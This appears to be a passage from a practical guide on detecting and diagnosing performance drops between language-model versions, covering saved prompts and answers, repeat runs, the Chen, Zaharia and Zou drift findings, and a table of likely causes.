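The tester can do the most useful work before performance drops. If the provider offers dated versions, the tester should use one rather than a name that always refers to the latest model. For every question, the tester should save the full prompt, the settings, the date and the raw answer.

A tester can rescore saved answers but can't put a new question to a model that the provider has withdrawn. In 2023, OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months. Someone who finds a better prompt for the new version after the old one is gone can't try it on the old one, and so can't calculate the residual gap. The best protection is to run several prompts while the old version is still available, including some rewordings, one prompt with demonstrations and one that asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate steps. Yes-or-no tests should include plenty of questions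 whose correct answer is yes and plenty whose correct answer is no.

It also helps to ask each version every question twice, to see how much its answers vary without an update. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave GPT-3.5 an opinion survey, 27% of its answers changed between the March and June versions. In repeat runs, the March version gave different answers on 2.8% of the questions and the June version on 7.0%, so most of the 27% came from the update.

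If the old version is still available when a drop appears, the tester should query the old and new versions alternately over several days, with every setting specified, so that a temporary fault affects both. The tester can also compare the old version's current answers with its saved ones. The table gives the most likely explanations, assuming that the provider hasn't changed the weights behind a dated version.

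| Result | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The app has got worse but the API has not | Hidden instructions, default settings or the app's handling of past messages |
| The old version has got worse too | A fault in serving, or a setting that the tester didn't specify |
| Only the new version is worse, and another prompt removes the gap between the two | An elicitation failure |
| Only the new version is worse, whichever prompt the tester tries | Possibly lost knowledge, but also a prompt that nobody has tried |

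Before settling on any of these, the tester should read the raw transcripts. Anyone who looked at the answers would have noticed the four-character replies, the formatting marks around the code and the sudden switch to Korean, but none of them could be identified from a percentage.

If the old version is gone and the tester saved answers to only one prompt, a better prompt can still show that the new version can do the task. If no prompt helps, the tester can report that the service did worse than before on those questions, on those dates and with those settings, but can't tell whether the model has forgotten anything.
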